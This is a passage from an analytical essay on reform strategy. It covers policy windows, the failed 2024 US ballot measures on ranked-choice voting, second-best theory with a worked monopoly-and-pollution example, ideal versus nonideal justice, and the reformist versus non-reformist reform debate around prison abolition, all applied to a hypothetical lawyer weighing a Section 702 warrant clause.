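The political scientist John Kingdon gave a less dramatic account of sudden change in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of how issues reach the top of the US government's agenda. He described three streams that run mostly independently: the problems officials pay attention to, the proposals specialists have worked out, and politics, meaning elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups. Now and then a crisis or an election brings them together, which Kingdon called a policy window. The window usually closes quickly, so officials tend to pick up a proposal that already exists, and people who start drafting after it opens are often too late.

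Some windows open on a schedule, for example when a law expires. The warrant clause has such a window now, because Congress must decide whether to restore Section 702. No expiring law forces Congress to reconsider its own rules or the way voters elect its members. A scandal or an unusual election would probably have to open that window. Analysts usually recognise these windows only afterwards, so Kingdon's theory gives the lawyer a reason to be ready but no way to predict when one will open.

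### The 2024 ballot campaigns

In 2024 American reformers used ballot measures in a record number of states to ask voters to change how elections work, rather than waiting for a better political moment. Most of the measures proposed open primaries, ranked-choice voting, or both. In these open primaries, candidates of all parties appear on one ballot and a set number advance. Under ranked-choice voting, voters rank the candidates. If nobody has a majority, the weakest candidates drop out and their votes pass to those voters' next choices. Supporters hoped that candidates who needed votes from outside their own party would be less extreme, which would in time change Congress.

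Voters in Arizona, Colorado, Idaho, Missouri, Montana, Nevada, Oregon and South Dakota rejected one or both ideas, according to the Associated Press analysis in ABC News' *Voters rejected historic election reforms across the US*. Reformers had raised about $110 million, far more than their opponents, according to campaign finance records. Unite America, a group that works to end party primaries, spent around $70 million in 2024. In Colorado, the watchdog site Exposed by CMD traced the largest gifts to Unite America's board co-chair, Kent Thiry, along with $2 million to the Walmart heir Ben Walton and $500,000 to Chevron. Nevada's voters had approved a similar measure in 2022, but the state requires two approvals in a row, and they voted no in 2024.

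Sherman (2024), *Unite America Statement On Initial Results Of Election Reform Ballot Initiatives*, lists seven states where initiatives to adopt one of these reforms lost. Laplace's rule of succession estimates a probability from a short record by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real results. With no wins in seven attempts, it gives the next attempt a (0 + 1) / (7 + 2) chance of winning, or about 11 percent. But all seven votes took place on the same day, in the same political climate. If a single national cause defeated them all, they count as something closer to one failure, and the estimate rises toward one in three. The losses are therefore stronger evidence that the reform will not win easily than that it is hopeless.

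Preference falsification is unlikely to rescue these proposals. Kuran defines a private preference as the position a person would take in a secret ballot, and the reformers held secret ballots and lost. Lack of money doesn't explain the losses either. The remaining explanations concern what kind of effort the campaigns made and what they asked for:

- Unite America's director, Nick Troiano, blamed opposition from both main parties and a polarised climate in which voters distrusted any change to the rules, as OPB's *Ballot measures to upend state election systems failed across the country* (2024) reported.
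- John Opdycke of the advocacy group Open Primaries said that some campaigns had started too early, relying on advertising without first building local support.
- Montana put the two ideas to voters separately, and open primaries won 49 percent while ranked-choice voting won 40, according to Brookings' *The future of the instant runoff election reform*. Campaigns that joined them may have lost votes by it.

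Reformers have an interest in blaming their tactics rather than their idea. Trent England, who leads a group opposed to ranked-choice voting, thinks most Americans are content with the traditional way of voting.

Alaska gives the reformers some support. Its voters narrowly adopted both reforms in 2020, and an attempt to repeal them failed in 2024 with 49.9 percent of the vote. A second attempt lost in November 2026 by 53.52 to 46.48 percent in unofficial results (Percival 2026, *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*). People may be more willing to keep a voting system they have used than to adopt one they haven't. But Alaska is one state, and in the same month Massachusetts voters refused to replace party primaries with nonpartisan ones.

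Winning might also have achieved less than the reformers hoped. The Associated Press looked at nearly 150 races held under ranked-choice rules in autumn 2024 and found only three candidates nationwide who won after trailing in first-choice votes. The political scientist Larry Jacobs sees little evidence that the system reduces polarisation. The lawyer therefore has reason to expect a smaller gain from success, as well as a lower chance of it.

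Voters do not reject all structural reform. Ruiz-Macias (2026), in *How Massachusetts Voters Decided on Nine Ballot Questions*, reported that more than 86 percent of the same Massachusetts voters chose to open their legislature and governor's office to public records requests. The state auditor, Diana DiZoglio, immediately warned lawmakers not to rewrite the law to protect themselves. She had reason to worry, because the results left the next step to the legislature, as Smith (2026) noted in *Mass. just tackled 9 ballot questions*. The United States has no national ballot initiative, so the lawyer could use a state ballot question to change how that state elects its members of Congress, but not to change Congress's own rules.

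### When institutions are already changing

All these estimates rely on the past, which may be a poor guide when institutions are changing quickly. In 2025 a contributor to the effective altruists' online forum, writing as jackva, argued that the movement had formed its views when nobody seriously threatened democratic institutions, and had kept them out of habit. By jackva's estimate, more than 95 percent of its members' work was "surgical", aimed at particular problems. Jackva argued that work on the system as a whole had become relatively more important, because institutions in flux can get much worse or better, so more depends on what people do now, and because surgical work relies on those institutions. For example, a campaign to persuade Congress to fund something is wasted if the president can refuse to spend the money.

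jackva was mainly thinking of defending the rule of law and checks and balances, and compared debates about voting systems to choosing a colour for the kitchen walls while the living room is on fire. So the argument gives the lawyer less reason to redesign Congress than to protect the powers it still has. It also applies to her warrant clause, which protects nobody unless the FBI obeys it and somebody can find out when it doesn't.

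Several people replied that this was one of the least neglected areas, since much of society already worries about democracy, and that nobody had offered a concrete project. Others said that money is hard to turn into political change, or that even experts disagree about what counts as an improvement in high-level politics and economics. jackva answered that ideas were scarce partly because people had put so little effort into finding them, and that the movement had funded other things whose routes to success were slow and uncertain. Another reader pointed out that preventing nuclear war doesn't look tractable either.

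A field can have many worried people and still have nobody drafting a particular law. jackva did not claim to know whether such gaps existed, but argued that someone should look for them before ruling the work out. A few months of research is worth spending on that, and is a much smaller commitment than a year of campaigning.

### Getting ready

Preparation mostly means doing the slow parts of a reform before anyone is ready to pass it. Someone has to draft the text, find out which members might support it, recruit local allies and try the idea somewhere small. Before the House reforms of 1975, the Democratic Study Group, a caucus of liberal members founded in 1959, had pressed for years to weaken committee chairs. The new members then provided the votes.

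Keeping a reform ready can cost far less than a campaign. One participant in the forum discussion guessed that developing strong evidence for a single reform would cost millions of dollars, compared with the $110 million that reformers raised for 2024. Whether the preparation is worthwhile depends on how often there is an opportunity to pass the reform. Suppose 50 people each spend a year keeping a reform of Congress ready, there is a 5 percent chance of an opportunity that year, and their work raises the chance of success, if the opportunity comes, from 1 percent to 11 percent.

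> Added chance of reform = 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005
>
> Each person's share = 0.005 / 50 = 1 in 10,000

If a reformed Congress is worth 1,000,000 units, as assumed earlier, each person's year of work on reform is worth 100 units, compared with at most 60 for the small project. If the chance of a window is only 1 percent a year, the value of a year on reform falls to 20 units. The two options are equal at 3 percent, or about one window every 33 years. Some of the reform work would still be useful the following year, which raises its value, although drafts go out of date and allies leave office.

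Nobody can easily check whether preparation of this kind has worked. *Is making the case for smaller government pointless?*, an article from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, answers a critic who wanted libertarians to give up on shrinking the state and concentrate on better regulation. The writer agrees that regulation offers easier gains, but thinks the British state would surely be bigger if the think tanks had never existed. That may be so, but the article offers no way to measure it, and an organisation that had achieved nothing could make the same claim. A group preparing for a window can at least set itself tests that don't depend on the window opening, such as whether a member of Congress has agreed to introduce its bill, or whether a city has tried the reform and kept it.

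## Does a partial repair make things better while the larger failure remains?

Congress may stay broken for decades, and any repair the lawyer wins in the meantime will have to work alongside whatever is still wrong. In 1956 two economists, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster, proved that fixing one fault may not make a country better off while others remain.

*The General Theory of Second Best* (1956, reprinted 1973) starts from the conditions an economy must meet to be fully efficient, such as every price equalling the cost of making one more unit. If one condition can't be met, reaching the best result still available usually means departing from the others too, even where people could easily meet them. The name "second best" came from the economist James Meade, who had worked through particular cases in a 1955 book on trade.

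The theorem shows only that we can't tell whether a repair helps by counting the faults that remain, not that partial repairs do harm. But it applies widely because, as David Wiens (2015) points out in *Assessing Ideal Theories*, the reason a condition is unmet doesn't matter. So the lawyer need not believe that Congress is beyond repair. It's enough that Congress will still be broken when the warrant clause takes effect.

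### A monopolist that pollutes

Suppose one factory is the only maker of some product. Buyers' demand is P = 100 − Q, so at a price of $60 they buy 40 units. Each unit costs $20 to make and does $30 of damage to people living downstream. This market has two defects, since the monopolist overcharges and pays nothing for the damage.

Total surplus is what the product is worth to its buyers, minus the cost of making it and the damage it does. Buyers value Q units at 100Q − Q²/2 (the area under the demand line), and each unit costs society $50, so:

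> Total surplus = 100Q − Q²/2 − 50Q = 50Q − Q²/2

Only the quantity sold matters, and it differs in each case.

- As things stand, selling Q units brings in (100 − Q) × Q, so one more unit adds 100 − 2Q to revenue. The monopolist expands until that equals its $20 cost, which gives Q = 40. Surplus is 2,000 − 800 = 1,200.
- If reformers end only the monopoly, competing firms push the price down to $20 and buyers take 80 units. Surplus is 4,000 − 3,200 = 800.
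- If they only tax the damage, at $30 a unit, the monopolist's cost rises to $50. Setting 100 − 2Q = 50 gives Q = 25, and surplus is 1,250 − 312.5 = 937.5.
- If they do both, competing firms charge $50 and buyers take 50 units. Surplus is 2,500 − 1,250 = 1,250.

Either repair alone makes things worse. The best output is 50, and the monopolist was already close to it because its high price discouraged people from buying a polluting product. Competition alone doubles output. Buyers gain 2,400, but the firm loses 1,600 in profit and pollution damage rises by 1,200, for a net loss of 400. The tax alone makes things worse by cutting an output that was already too low.

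When only one defect can be fixed, the best policy looks strange. If the monopoly will remain, the government should subsidise the polluter by $20 a unit, which raises output to 50. If nobody can tax the damage, a regulator should cap the price at $50, even though this leaves the firm a large profit. Either policy achieves the full 1,250, but only because everything in this example depends on one quantity. With many products, the second-best policy usually falls short of the ideal.

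People downstream would object to the subsidy with good reason, because it raises their damage from 1,200 to 1,500, while the tax would have cut it to 750. A dollar to the factory's owners counts the same in total surplus as a dollar to its victims. A reformer who cares more about the victims can reasonably prefer the tax, even though it yields a lower total surplus.

### When one repair is enough to help

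The example depends on two defects that push output in opposite directions, and on their size. If the damage is below $20 a unit, ending the monopoly alone would help. If it is above about $53, taxing the damage alone would help. Between those figures, either repair alone would make things worse.

Suppose instead that the defects are in separate places. A monopolist in one town makes something harmless, competing factories in another make something that pollutes, and sales of one product don't affect sales of the other. If demand and costs are as before, ending the monopoly adds 800 and taxing the pollution adds 450, with or without the other repair.

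Two defects can also distort output in the same direction. Suppose the polluting factories compete with one another and the government subsidises them by $20 a unit. The price falls to zero, buyers take 100 units, and the surplus is zero. Ending the subsidy raises the surplus to $800. Taxing the damage while keeping the subsidy raises it to $1,050.

| How the defects interact | As things stand | Repair the first only | Repair the second only | Repair both |
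|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed (monopoly, untaxed damage) | 1,200 | 800 | 937.5 | 1,250 |
| Unrelated (monopoly in one market, damage in another) | 3,200 | 4,000 | 3,650 | 4,450 |
| Reinforcing (subsidy, untaxed damage) | 0 | 800 | 1,050 | 1,250 |

In the bottom row, a repair is worth more while the other defect remains. Ending the subsidy adds 800 if the damage is untaxed, but only 200 if it is already taxed. Evidence that the larger failure will persist may therefore strengthen the case for the small repair.

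Economists use the term separability for cases where the small problem and the larger failure are unrelated, and Wiens (2019) notes in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* that they regard such cases as rare. Most of the thousands of products in an economy affect some others. But a weak connection between the two problems usually changes how much a repair helps without turning the gain into a loss.

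Yew-Kwang Ng, an economist, thought that officials who know too little to calculate the best policy should follow the ordinary rules. Suppose the ideal tax is $30, but another defect has moved the best tax to either $20 or $40, with equal chances, and the loss is the square of the error. A tax of $30 is off by $10 either way, for a loss of 100. A tax of $20 has a loss of zero half the time and 400 the other half, for an average of 200. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, disputes that this justifies applying ideal rules one at a time, because the effect of any one change depends on its context.

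Ng's argument works only when officials have no idea which way the other defect pushes. In the factory case they would know, because a lower price clearly means more sales and more pollution. People can often work out the direction even when they can't draw a demand curve, as they can't for a better Congress. This answers much of *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, a Cato Journal article which argues that the theory suits blackboard demonstrations and can't help with public issues.

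### Judging a step by where it leads

Political philosophers face the same problem with justice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls first described a fully just society, assuming that its members comply with its rules and that conditions are favourable. He thought people needed this "ideal theory" before they could deal systematically with actual injustice. John Simmons defended that order in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010). On his account, a reform should be morally permissible, politically possible and a step toward a just society. A reformer may therefore refuse an improvement that won't lead to further progress, or accept a temporary loss on the way to something better. On this view, it would be right to end the factory's monopoly first if the tax were sure to follow.

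The lawyer could apply this to the warrant clause by asking whether a just state would have such a rule and whether the clause would obstruct later steps. The clause probably passes both tests. But she sees almost no chance of the larger reform, so she can't justify a loss now by pointing to later gains. If she ended the monopoly and the tax never came, she would have reduced 1,200 to 800.

Wiens draws a similar lesson from the theorem. Unless people have good reason to expect that they'll reach an ideal, they have no good reason to expect that moving closer to it will improve things. He doesn't think this defeats Simmons, because it doesn't apply to ideals that people have a fair chance of reaching. But it means that Simmons's followers must supply evidence about those chances, which philosophers seldom do.

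### Comparing without an ideal

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that people can compare two societies without knowing what a perfect one looks like, just as they can see that Mount McKinley is higher than Kilimanjaro without knowing that Everest is the highest mountain. Kamm explains in *Sen on Justice and Rights* that Sen also accepts that some comparisons will have no answer, and wants people to remove injustices they can recognise. Nor does Sen think that knowing the ideal would be enough to settle the comparisons. For example, someone who prefers red wine to white may prefer either to a mixture, even though the mixture is closer to red than white wine is.

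On this view, the lawyer can ignore the perfect Congress and ask whether Americans would be better off with or without the clause under the Congress they have. This approach handles the second-best problem well as long as she compares all the effects of each option. A follower of Sen who compared 1,200 with 800 would leave the monopoly alone. The advice to remove recognisable injustices is riskier, because someone following it may easily notice the overcharging but overlook the people downstream.

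Amartya Sen argues that we can judge one arrangement more just than another without knowing what perfect justice is, just as we can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing that Everest is the highest. Simmons replies that someone who only wants to be higher can ignore Everest, but someone who wants to reach the top has to know where it is, because some lesser peaks lie on the route and others don't. This reply has force for a movement planning over a century, but much less for a person with one year to give and no expectation of reaching the top.

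Another objection is that an ideal can be useful without being necessary or sufficient. In *Against Ideal Guidance*, Wiens (2014) compares an ideal to a travel guide, which nobody needs for a good holiday and can't guarantee one. He thinks critics of ideals have to show that the guide is misleading or uninformative, and he tries to show this himself.

### What ideals are good for

Wiens notes that Rawls's principles are the best ones given Rawls's assumptions, such as citizens who willingly comply with just rules and a society closed to the rest of the world. If those assumptions fit the actual world, reformers can find that out only by studying what is feasible, and once they know the best feasible arrangement they no longer need the ideal. If the assumptions don't fit, reformers might hope that the best feasible arrangement is the one most like the ideal, but to check that, they would still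 have to find the best feasible arrangement first.

Wiens also doubts that ideals can rank the options. Rawls's difference principle allows inequality only if it makes the worst-off as well off as possible. Suppose rich investors can threaten to move their money abroad. If society gives in, the poorest get $20,000 and the richest get $2.6 million. If it refuses, the poorest get $18,000 and the richest get $900,000. The difference principle favours giving in. Wiens thinks many people who share Rawls's belief in equal citizenship would refuse, so a principle designed for a society without such threats can mislead people who live with them.

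Eva Erman and Niklas Möller objected in 2022 that nobody can identify the best feasible arrangement without some theory of what makes it best. Wiens accepted that their criticisms were "largely correct" and published a revised version of his argument. In *The Best and the Rest* (2024), the draft of a book that came out in 2025, Wiens says he thinks people can't use models of an ideal society to choose goals or judge institutions, but can use them to work out what words such as "freedom" and "equality" mean. The lawyer might use a model of an ideal Congress to clarify what she means by "accountable", but she can't use it to find out whether a warrant rule will work under the present Congress.

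Wolfgang Schwarz, another philosopher, defends more of the ordinary intuition that a partial repair makes things better. If people describe societies by things that are good in themselves, and more of each is always better, he finds it plausible that the best society within reach is also the closest to the ideal. So the lawyer can usually treat more privacy or more safety as progress, but not more competition or more warrants, which are means. Wiens argues that the second-best problem also applies to values. In his view, a society stuck with the wrong balance between freedom and security may have to give up the ideal balance between freedom and equality. His worked model doesn't establish this, because both balances in it reduce to the same equation (freedom = 2 × equality² × security²), so a society that misses one has to miss the other.

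### Gaus's nearest hill

Gaus's choice between local improvement and the ideal comes from the same interaction between defects. The factory example starts at a local peak of 1,200. Ending the monopoly alone lowers this to 800, and taxing the damage alone lowers it to 937.5, but doing both raises it to the maximum of 1,250. A reformer who makes one change at a time and requires each to be an improvement would therefore make neither.

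If the surpluses are yearly, a country that ends the monopoly before introducing the tax loses 400 for each year between the two reforms, then gains 50 a year over where it began. Each year of waiting therefore takes eight years to recover. If the country introduces the tax first, it loses 262.5 for each year of waiting, which takes a little over five years to recover. Reforming in stages looks even worse if the second reform may never come.

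Real reformers also don't know how high the far peak is, which is why Gaus preferred the nearer one. An essayist for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, once believed that justice required abolishing the state. He or she now describes the choice as either to "just go up" or to take a risky bet that later benefits will make up for clear moral harm now. Hankins, Muldoon and Wiens (2026), in *Pursuing social progress*, agree that there is a trade-off, and say philosophers' usual methods are too speculative to show how large it is. They propose estimating it with a framework of structured thought experiments, and present their first results as a starting point.

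Gaus's advice to the lawyer is to take the clause if it improves on the country's current situation. This is sensible for someone with a year to spend, but it has two weaknesses. Looking only for single improvements would miss cases where a legislature could avoid a temporary worsening by putting two changes in one bill. The improvement may also not last. *On Being Radical for Non-Ideal Reasons* (2018), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, supposes that the social-democratic balance of equality and freedom is unstable because markets eventually escape government controls. If that's right, some moderate gains will last only while unusual conditions do.

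Wiens (2017) objects instead that the landscape metaphor hides how anyone decides which places are high. He also thinks Gaus's favoured "Open Society" resembles the ideals Gaus rejects. This second objection weakens Gaus's alternative to ideals more than it weakens his warning about distant ones.

*Social Reform in a Complex World*, published in the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy, accepts that separate solutions can interact and set back justice in the long run, and that nobody can reliably steer toward an ideal. It proposes favouring changes that make institutions easier to improve further, whatever the eventual goal. For the lawyer, this might mean adding a rule that the FBI must publish how often it searches for Americans, so that the next Congress can see whether the clause works.

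### Which other defect was holding this one in check?

Without calculating a surplus, a reformer can test a repair by asking what the fault currently discourages and whether some other fault makes that thing harmful. The factory's high price, for example, discouraged buying, which was harmful because nobody charged for the damage. If the fault discourages little, or only something harmless, the repair is probably safe.

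People sometimes disagree about whether a partial repair helps. Samuel Huntington, an American political scientist, argued in 1968 that a rigid, overcentralised bureaucracy could be worse if it were honest, because bribes let people get round bad rules. If so, stopping bribery while the bad rules remain could do harm. The economist Gunnar Myrdal thought that officials caused delays on purpose to attract bribes, in which case stopping bribery would also reduce red tape. Someone deciding whether to fight bribery in a particular office would have to find out which is happening there.

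Charity can also leave some people worse off. Zuolo reports the criticism that when donors pay for alternatives to state schools, the families who use them are often not the poorest. Once these families leave, they stop pressing the state schools to improve, and the poorest children stay behind in worse schools. A donor who measured only the new school's results would miss this harm.

The warrant clause does fairly well. Warrantless searches are quick and may make up for a slow court, so requiring a judge's approval could delay urgent ones. An emergency exception would solve most of that problem. Agents who need a warrant might also buy more data from commercial brokers, which would cancel some of the privacy gain, but probably not all of it. Congress's weak oversight seems to work like the subsidy in the table. It makes warrantless searches more dangerous, so a judge's check is worth more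 while the oversight stays weak.

Refusing to restore Section 702 at all is harder to judge. US agencies also collect communications abroad under a presidential order, and the court that approves Section 702 surveillance doesn't supervise that collection. Some of the surveillance could move to that order, which has looser rules. Campaigners who would rather have no law than one that doesn't require warrants need to estimate how much would move.

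## Do small reforms bring larger ones nearer or put them off?

A warrant rule could work well under the present Congress and also make it more or less likely that Americans ever get a better Congress. People who campaign for small reforms often hope that a win will build **momentum** by teaching them how to win again, bringing them allies and leaving the public wanting more. Critics fear that it will breed **complacency**, because once the worst harm has gone, supporters stop campaigning and the institution that caused it looks more acceptable.

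Either effect could matter more than the reform itself. The lawyer can add it to her formula:

> Value of winning the small reform = g + m × G

As before, g is the direct gain (100 units) and G is the value of a reformed Congress (1,000,000 units). The new term, m, is how much the win changes the chance of reforming Congress. If the win raises that chance by 1 in 10,000, it is worth 200 units instead of 100. If it lowers the chance by 1 in 10,000, it is worth nothing, and a larger drop makes it harmful.

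Nobody can estimate precisely how much a small reform changes the probability of a larger one. People have therefore argued mostly about how small reforms could bring larger ones nearer or put them off, using case histories and, more recently, experiments that measure something cruder than the change in probability.

### Small wins

The best-known argument that small reforms build momentum for larger ones is Karl Weick's *Small Wins* (1984). Weick, an organisational psychologist, thought that people who describe a problem as enormous make themselves worse at solving it. Psychologists had found that some agitation improves performance but too much damages it, especially on difficult tasks. Weick therefore advised breaking a large problem into pieces that people feel able to handle.

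Karl Weick defined a small win as "a concrete, complete, implemented outcome of moderate importance". One win makes another more likely because the next solvable problem becomes easier to see and new allies arrive with their own solutions. Money and staff also flow towards winners, who can then try something slightly larger. Each win also helps show where the resistance lies.

One of Weick's examples is William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the US Environmental Protection Agency. He had a mandate to clean up everything, but he began with water pollution because an obscure 80-year-old law already let him sue cities over it. On the agency's first day he announced lawsuits against five major cities. The agency made quick progress and built a long series of successes on it.

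Weick thinks small wins are also harder to undo. Someone who loses count while counting 1,000 sheets of paper may have to recount as many as 999. If they stack the sheets in hundreds as they go, they have to recount at most nine stacks and 99 loose sheets. Similarly, a change of government may interrupt a campaign without destroying what it has already won, though how long laws last is a separate question.

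This makes momentum plausible, but Weick chose his examples because they had worked, and some of them could be used as evidence against it. He admired the Pittsburgh Steelers, an American football team, for beating weak opponents so reliably. They won 59 games and lost 1 against teams with losing records, but won 29 and lost 26 against teams with winning records, which doesn't suggest that easy wins make hard ones more likely. He also noted that feminists had more success in changing sexist language than in passing the Equal Rights Amendment. A critic could argue from this that the small victory did not bring the large one.

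His industrial example is five DuPont rayon plants, where minor technical changes produced over two thirds of the fall in costs between 1929 and 1960. But ten to fifteen years after a major change, the minor improvements had almost stopped. If laws follow the same pattern, amending them clause by clause will eventually bring little further improvement unless somebody changes their structure.

Weick thought that campaigners win small reforms by taking whatever opportunities arise, and that at best these wins point in the same general direction rather than leading step by step to a chosen goal. Winning the warrant clause might well help the lawyer win another limit on surveillance, because the same members of Congress could support both. Weick gives her much less reason to expect it to help change how Congress works.

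### Reformist and non-reformist reforms

In the 1960s, many French socialists refused to fight for improvements within capitalism because they feared that better conditions would make workers content with it. The Austrian-French writer André Gorz agreed that the danger was real but thought refusal was worse, because a movement that only waits for a revolution never builds the strength to bring one about (Engler and Engler, 2021, *André Gorz and the Path Between Reform and Revolution*).

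His answer was the **non-reformist reform**, a limited change that people choose because it also weakens the structure it leaves in place. Gorz was vague about how to recognise one, but Engler and Engler find some recurring themes:

- Campaigners should present the reform openly as part of a larger programme, so that allies who want only the reform don't set the goal.
- The people who benefit should win it themselves. Workers who force a raise of $1 an hour through a strike learn that they have power, while workers who receive the same raise as a gift do not.
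- The reform should shift power, so that the next fight is easier.

Engler and Engler also describe how ordinary victories weaken a movement. Supporters drift away after a partial gain and sometimes never return. Politicians take the credit at the signing ceremony, and the best organisers accept jobs administering the new programme. They present this as the long experience of social movements but do not count how often it happens.

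The American legal scholar Amna Akbar turned Gorz's idea into a more detailed contrast with ordinary law reform. In *Non-Reformist Reforms and Struggles over Life, Death, and Democracy* (2023), she argues that a non-reformist campaign looks beyond changes in the law and treats politics as a conflict rather than a matter for neutral experts. It tries to shift the balance of power and builds mass organisations whose members learn to govern.

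Akbar offers the campaign against a police training centre in Atlanta, which opponents call Cop City, as a clear example. The campaign opposed a physical expansion of policing and brought together environmentalists, socialists and Black community groups. In September 2021 the city council approved the lease by 10 votes to 4, although 70 percent of the residents who called in during sixteen hours of public comment opposed it. The centre opened in 2025. Akbar thinks that losing the vote enlarged the struggle. That may be right, but if a lost vote counts as progress because it recruits people, it is hard to say what would count as failure.

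Akbar concedes that the line between reformist and non-reformist reforms is blurry. Suppose a coalition demands a 5 percent cut in a police budget. One member organisation wants the cut as a step towards abolishing the police, and another wants it because it thinks the public would trust a slightly smaller force more. For Akbar, the demand is non-reformist only if the campaign treats it as one step in a longer struggle.

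The warrant clause does poorly by these standards. Lobbyists would negotiate it, and it would give power to judges rather than to the people whose messages the FBI reads. It would probably also be part of a law restoring Section 702, and members of Congress could then defend Section 702 as reformed. The reporting rule for FBI searches would do better, because outsiders could use the figures in the next campaign.

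### The dispute over prison abolition

American prison abolitionists have put Gorz's distinction to the most use. They want to end imprisonment by removing the conditions that lead to crime, and many of them judge proposals by whether they bring that closer. The geographer Ruth Wilson Gilmore, a leading abolitionist, favours changes that "unravel rather than widen the net of social control". Other abolitionists sort common proposals like this:

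| Proposal | How many abolitionists class it | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Body cameras and training for police | Reformist | They bring the police more money and public trust |
| New, more humane jails to replace decaying ones | Reformist | They extend the life of the system |
| Electronic monitoring instead of prison | Reformist | The state still controls people, and a breach can send them to prison |
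| Removing police from schools | Non-reformist | It reduces the area that police control |

In *Promise or Peril?* (2023), Rachel Barkow makes the main case against using the distinction to reject reforms. Barkow, a law professor who has served on the US Sentencing Commission, also wants far fewer people in prison. She grants that talk of abolition may widen the range of ideas the public will consider and make other reforms look moderate. But she thinks abolitionists who oppose modest reforms sacrifice people now in prison to a future that will never arrive.

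Her chief example is Proposition 47, which California's voters passed in 2014. It reduced certain drug and theft felonies to misdemeanours and applied to people already serving sentences. Gilmore criticised support for it because she thought it reinforced the idea that other prisoners deserve to be in prison. Within three years, almost 4,700 people had won new sentences and left prison. Barkow says none of that would have happened if the abolitionists who opposed the measure had succeeded. Some abolitionists also opposed the First Step Act, a 2018 federal law that lets some prisoners earn early release, because it excluded certain offences and used a risk score that they expected to disadvantage people of colour.

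Barkow says that much depends on how likely prisons are to disappear, which she thinks is very unlikely. Even the Nordic countries, whose prisons are far more humane, have not abolished them. Suppose a prison holds 100 people and a bill would free the 40 whom voters find easiest to forgive. Even if passing it ended all hope for the other 60, holding out for a bill that frees everybody would be better only if that bill had more than a 40 percent chance of passing, and few abolitionists would claim the odds are that high.

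The calculation changes if the choice also affects people who have not yet gone to prison. Suppose a later reform would keep 10,000 people out of prison, and the compromise makes that reform one percentage point less likely. On average, 100 more people would then go to prison, which is more than the 40 the compromise frees. Barkow's argument is therefore strongest for people in prison today, while her opponents' case depends on a long-run effect that nobody has measured.

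*Prison Abolition Is Pragmatic*, a reply in Defector by an abolitionist social scientist, argues that abolitionists are the better strategists because freeing only the prisoners whom voters find sympathetic leaves a much harder campaign for the rest, who make up most of the prison population. The writer also denies that abolitionists ignore people who are incarcerated now, and cites the fight over Rikers Island, New York City's main jail complex.

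In 2017 Mayor Bill de Blasio announced a plan to close Rikers by 2027, once the city had built new jails. The abolitionists of No New Jails wanted the city to cut the number of prisoners immediately and build nothing. They feared that a later mayor would keep both the old jails and the new ones. During the Covid-19 pandemic the jail population fell below 4,000, the lowest since 1946, yet the city demolished no jails. Under the next mayor, Eric Adams, the population rose again to nearly 6,000, and the jails commissioner testified that it would not fall to the planned 3,300 by 2027.

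The abolitionists predicted this well, but that doesn't show the city would have adopted their own plan, since they lost. The case suggests that whether a reform adds to an institution's capacity is a more useful test than whether it makes the institution look legitimate. A new jail gives later governments cells to fill, whereas Proposition 47 gave the state nothing it could use against anyone. Campaigners can check a reform's effect on capacity much more easily than they can guess its effect on reputation.

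After the 2014 protests over a police killing in Ferguson, Missouri, the Obama administration promoted body cameras, while abolitionists warned that they would extend surveillance without reducing violence. A randomised trial with more than 2,000 police officers in Washington, DC, later found no detectable effect on the use of force. The Defector writer concludes that the cameras wasted a rare opportunity. That is true only if something better could have passed in 2014, which is much harder to show.

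### Can anyone tell the two kinds of reform apart?

The legal philosopher Daniel Fryer, in *Reforming Abolition* (2025), doubts that the distinction between reformist and non-reformist changes can guide anyone. Ending cash bail, which keeps poor defendants in jail before trial, could count as non-reformist because it means fewer people behind bars, or as reformist because prison looks fairer if everyone inside has been convicted. Making police officers carry personal liability insurance might restrain them or improve their image. Almost any change short of abolition could make a system look more legitimate, but it could also expose a flaw that leads people to demand more.

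Fryer adds that bills change as legislators bargain over them, so a radical demand may become a modest law. Fryer also argues that a modest win can draw the people it helps into the movement, and that supporters can stop campaigning after a radical win. Akbar accepts that last point.

She could reply that she never offered a checklist, since she thinks movements should judge each demand in its own time and place. That is a fair defence of using the idea to start an argument within a movement, but not of using the label to decide that a reform should fail, which is what Barkow and Fryer object to.

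Others criticize the idea from the opposite side, as one more way for the state to absorb its opponents. Honeywell (2025), in *Non-reformist reforms towards abolition*, answers that activists who relieve suffering need a way to check whether they are also strengthening the system that causes it, and illustrates this with the British abolitionist group Sisters Uncut.

Fryer also warns about partial success, which is another case of the second-best problem. Libertarians who want a smaller state may join a campaign to cut the police but will not support the housing, schools and jobs that abolitionists want in their place. Poor neighbourhoods could then have more crime and no new help. He compares this to the 1994 crime act. Many Black politicians wanted action on crime but preferred a bill with more money for prevention, and Congress took their concern as support for the harsher law.

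Some abolitionists think that relieving present suffering can matter more than strategy. Jamelia Morgan, in *Abolition in the Interstices*, considers lawsuits that win medical treatment for prisoners. These lawsuits are reformist by any test because they leave the prison as it was, but without them people may die. Elections for local prosecutor pose a similar problem. Working for a lenient candidate lends support to the system, but staying out may help a harsher candidate win. Morgan concludes that abolitionist groups need not be pure, but they should know why they choose each strategy. Harawa (2024) likewise starts from the suffering that prisons cause and finds value in reform, in abolition and in shrinking the system.

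Even someone who judges actions only by their consequences can easily defend Morgan's lawsuits, because one prisoner's medical treatment will hardly affect what the country thinks of prisons. The two goals conflict more when a group has only enough lawyers for either the medical case or a campaign to close the prison. A person who thinks she owes something to the sick prisoner in particular won't accept a slightly better chance of closure as a substitute.

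### Experiments on nudges and carbon taxes

For a long time, the claim that small measures weaken support for large ones had little evidence behind it. A **nudge** changes how a choice is presented but leaves people free to choose either way. In 2017 the economist Richard Thaler, who helped popularise nudges, observed that a warning about their side effects cited only an op-ed by George Loewenstein and Peter Ubel. *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* recounts that two researchers read Thaler's remark and wondered why nobody had tested the idea. They then ran six experiments with Loewenstein.

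In most of the experiments, people imagined deciding whether to introduce a carbon tax. Some could choose only the tax or nothing, while others could also choose a nudge that enrols households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opt out. Later experiments varied which policy people considered first, and some replaced the carbon tax with a larger Social Security tax and the electricity nudge with automatic enrolment in a workplace pension.

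| Larger policy and nudge | People compared | Support for the tax alone or first | Support with the nudge available or first |
|---|---|---|---|
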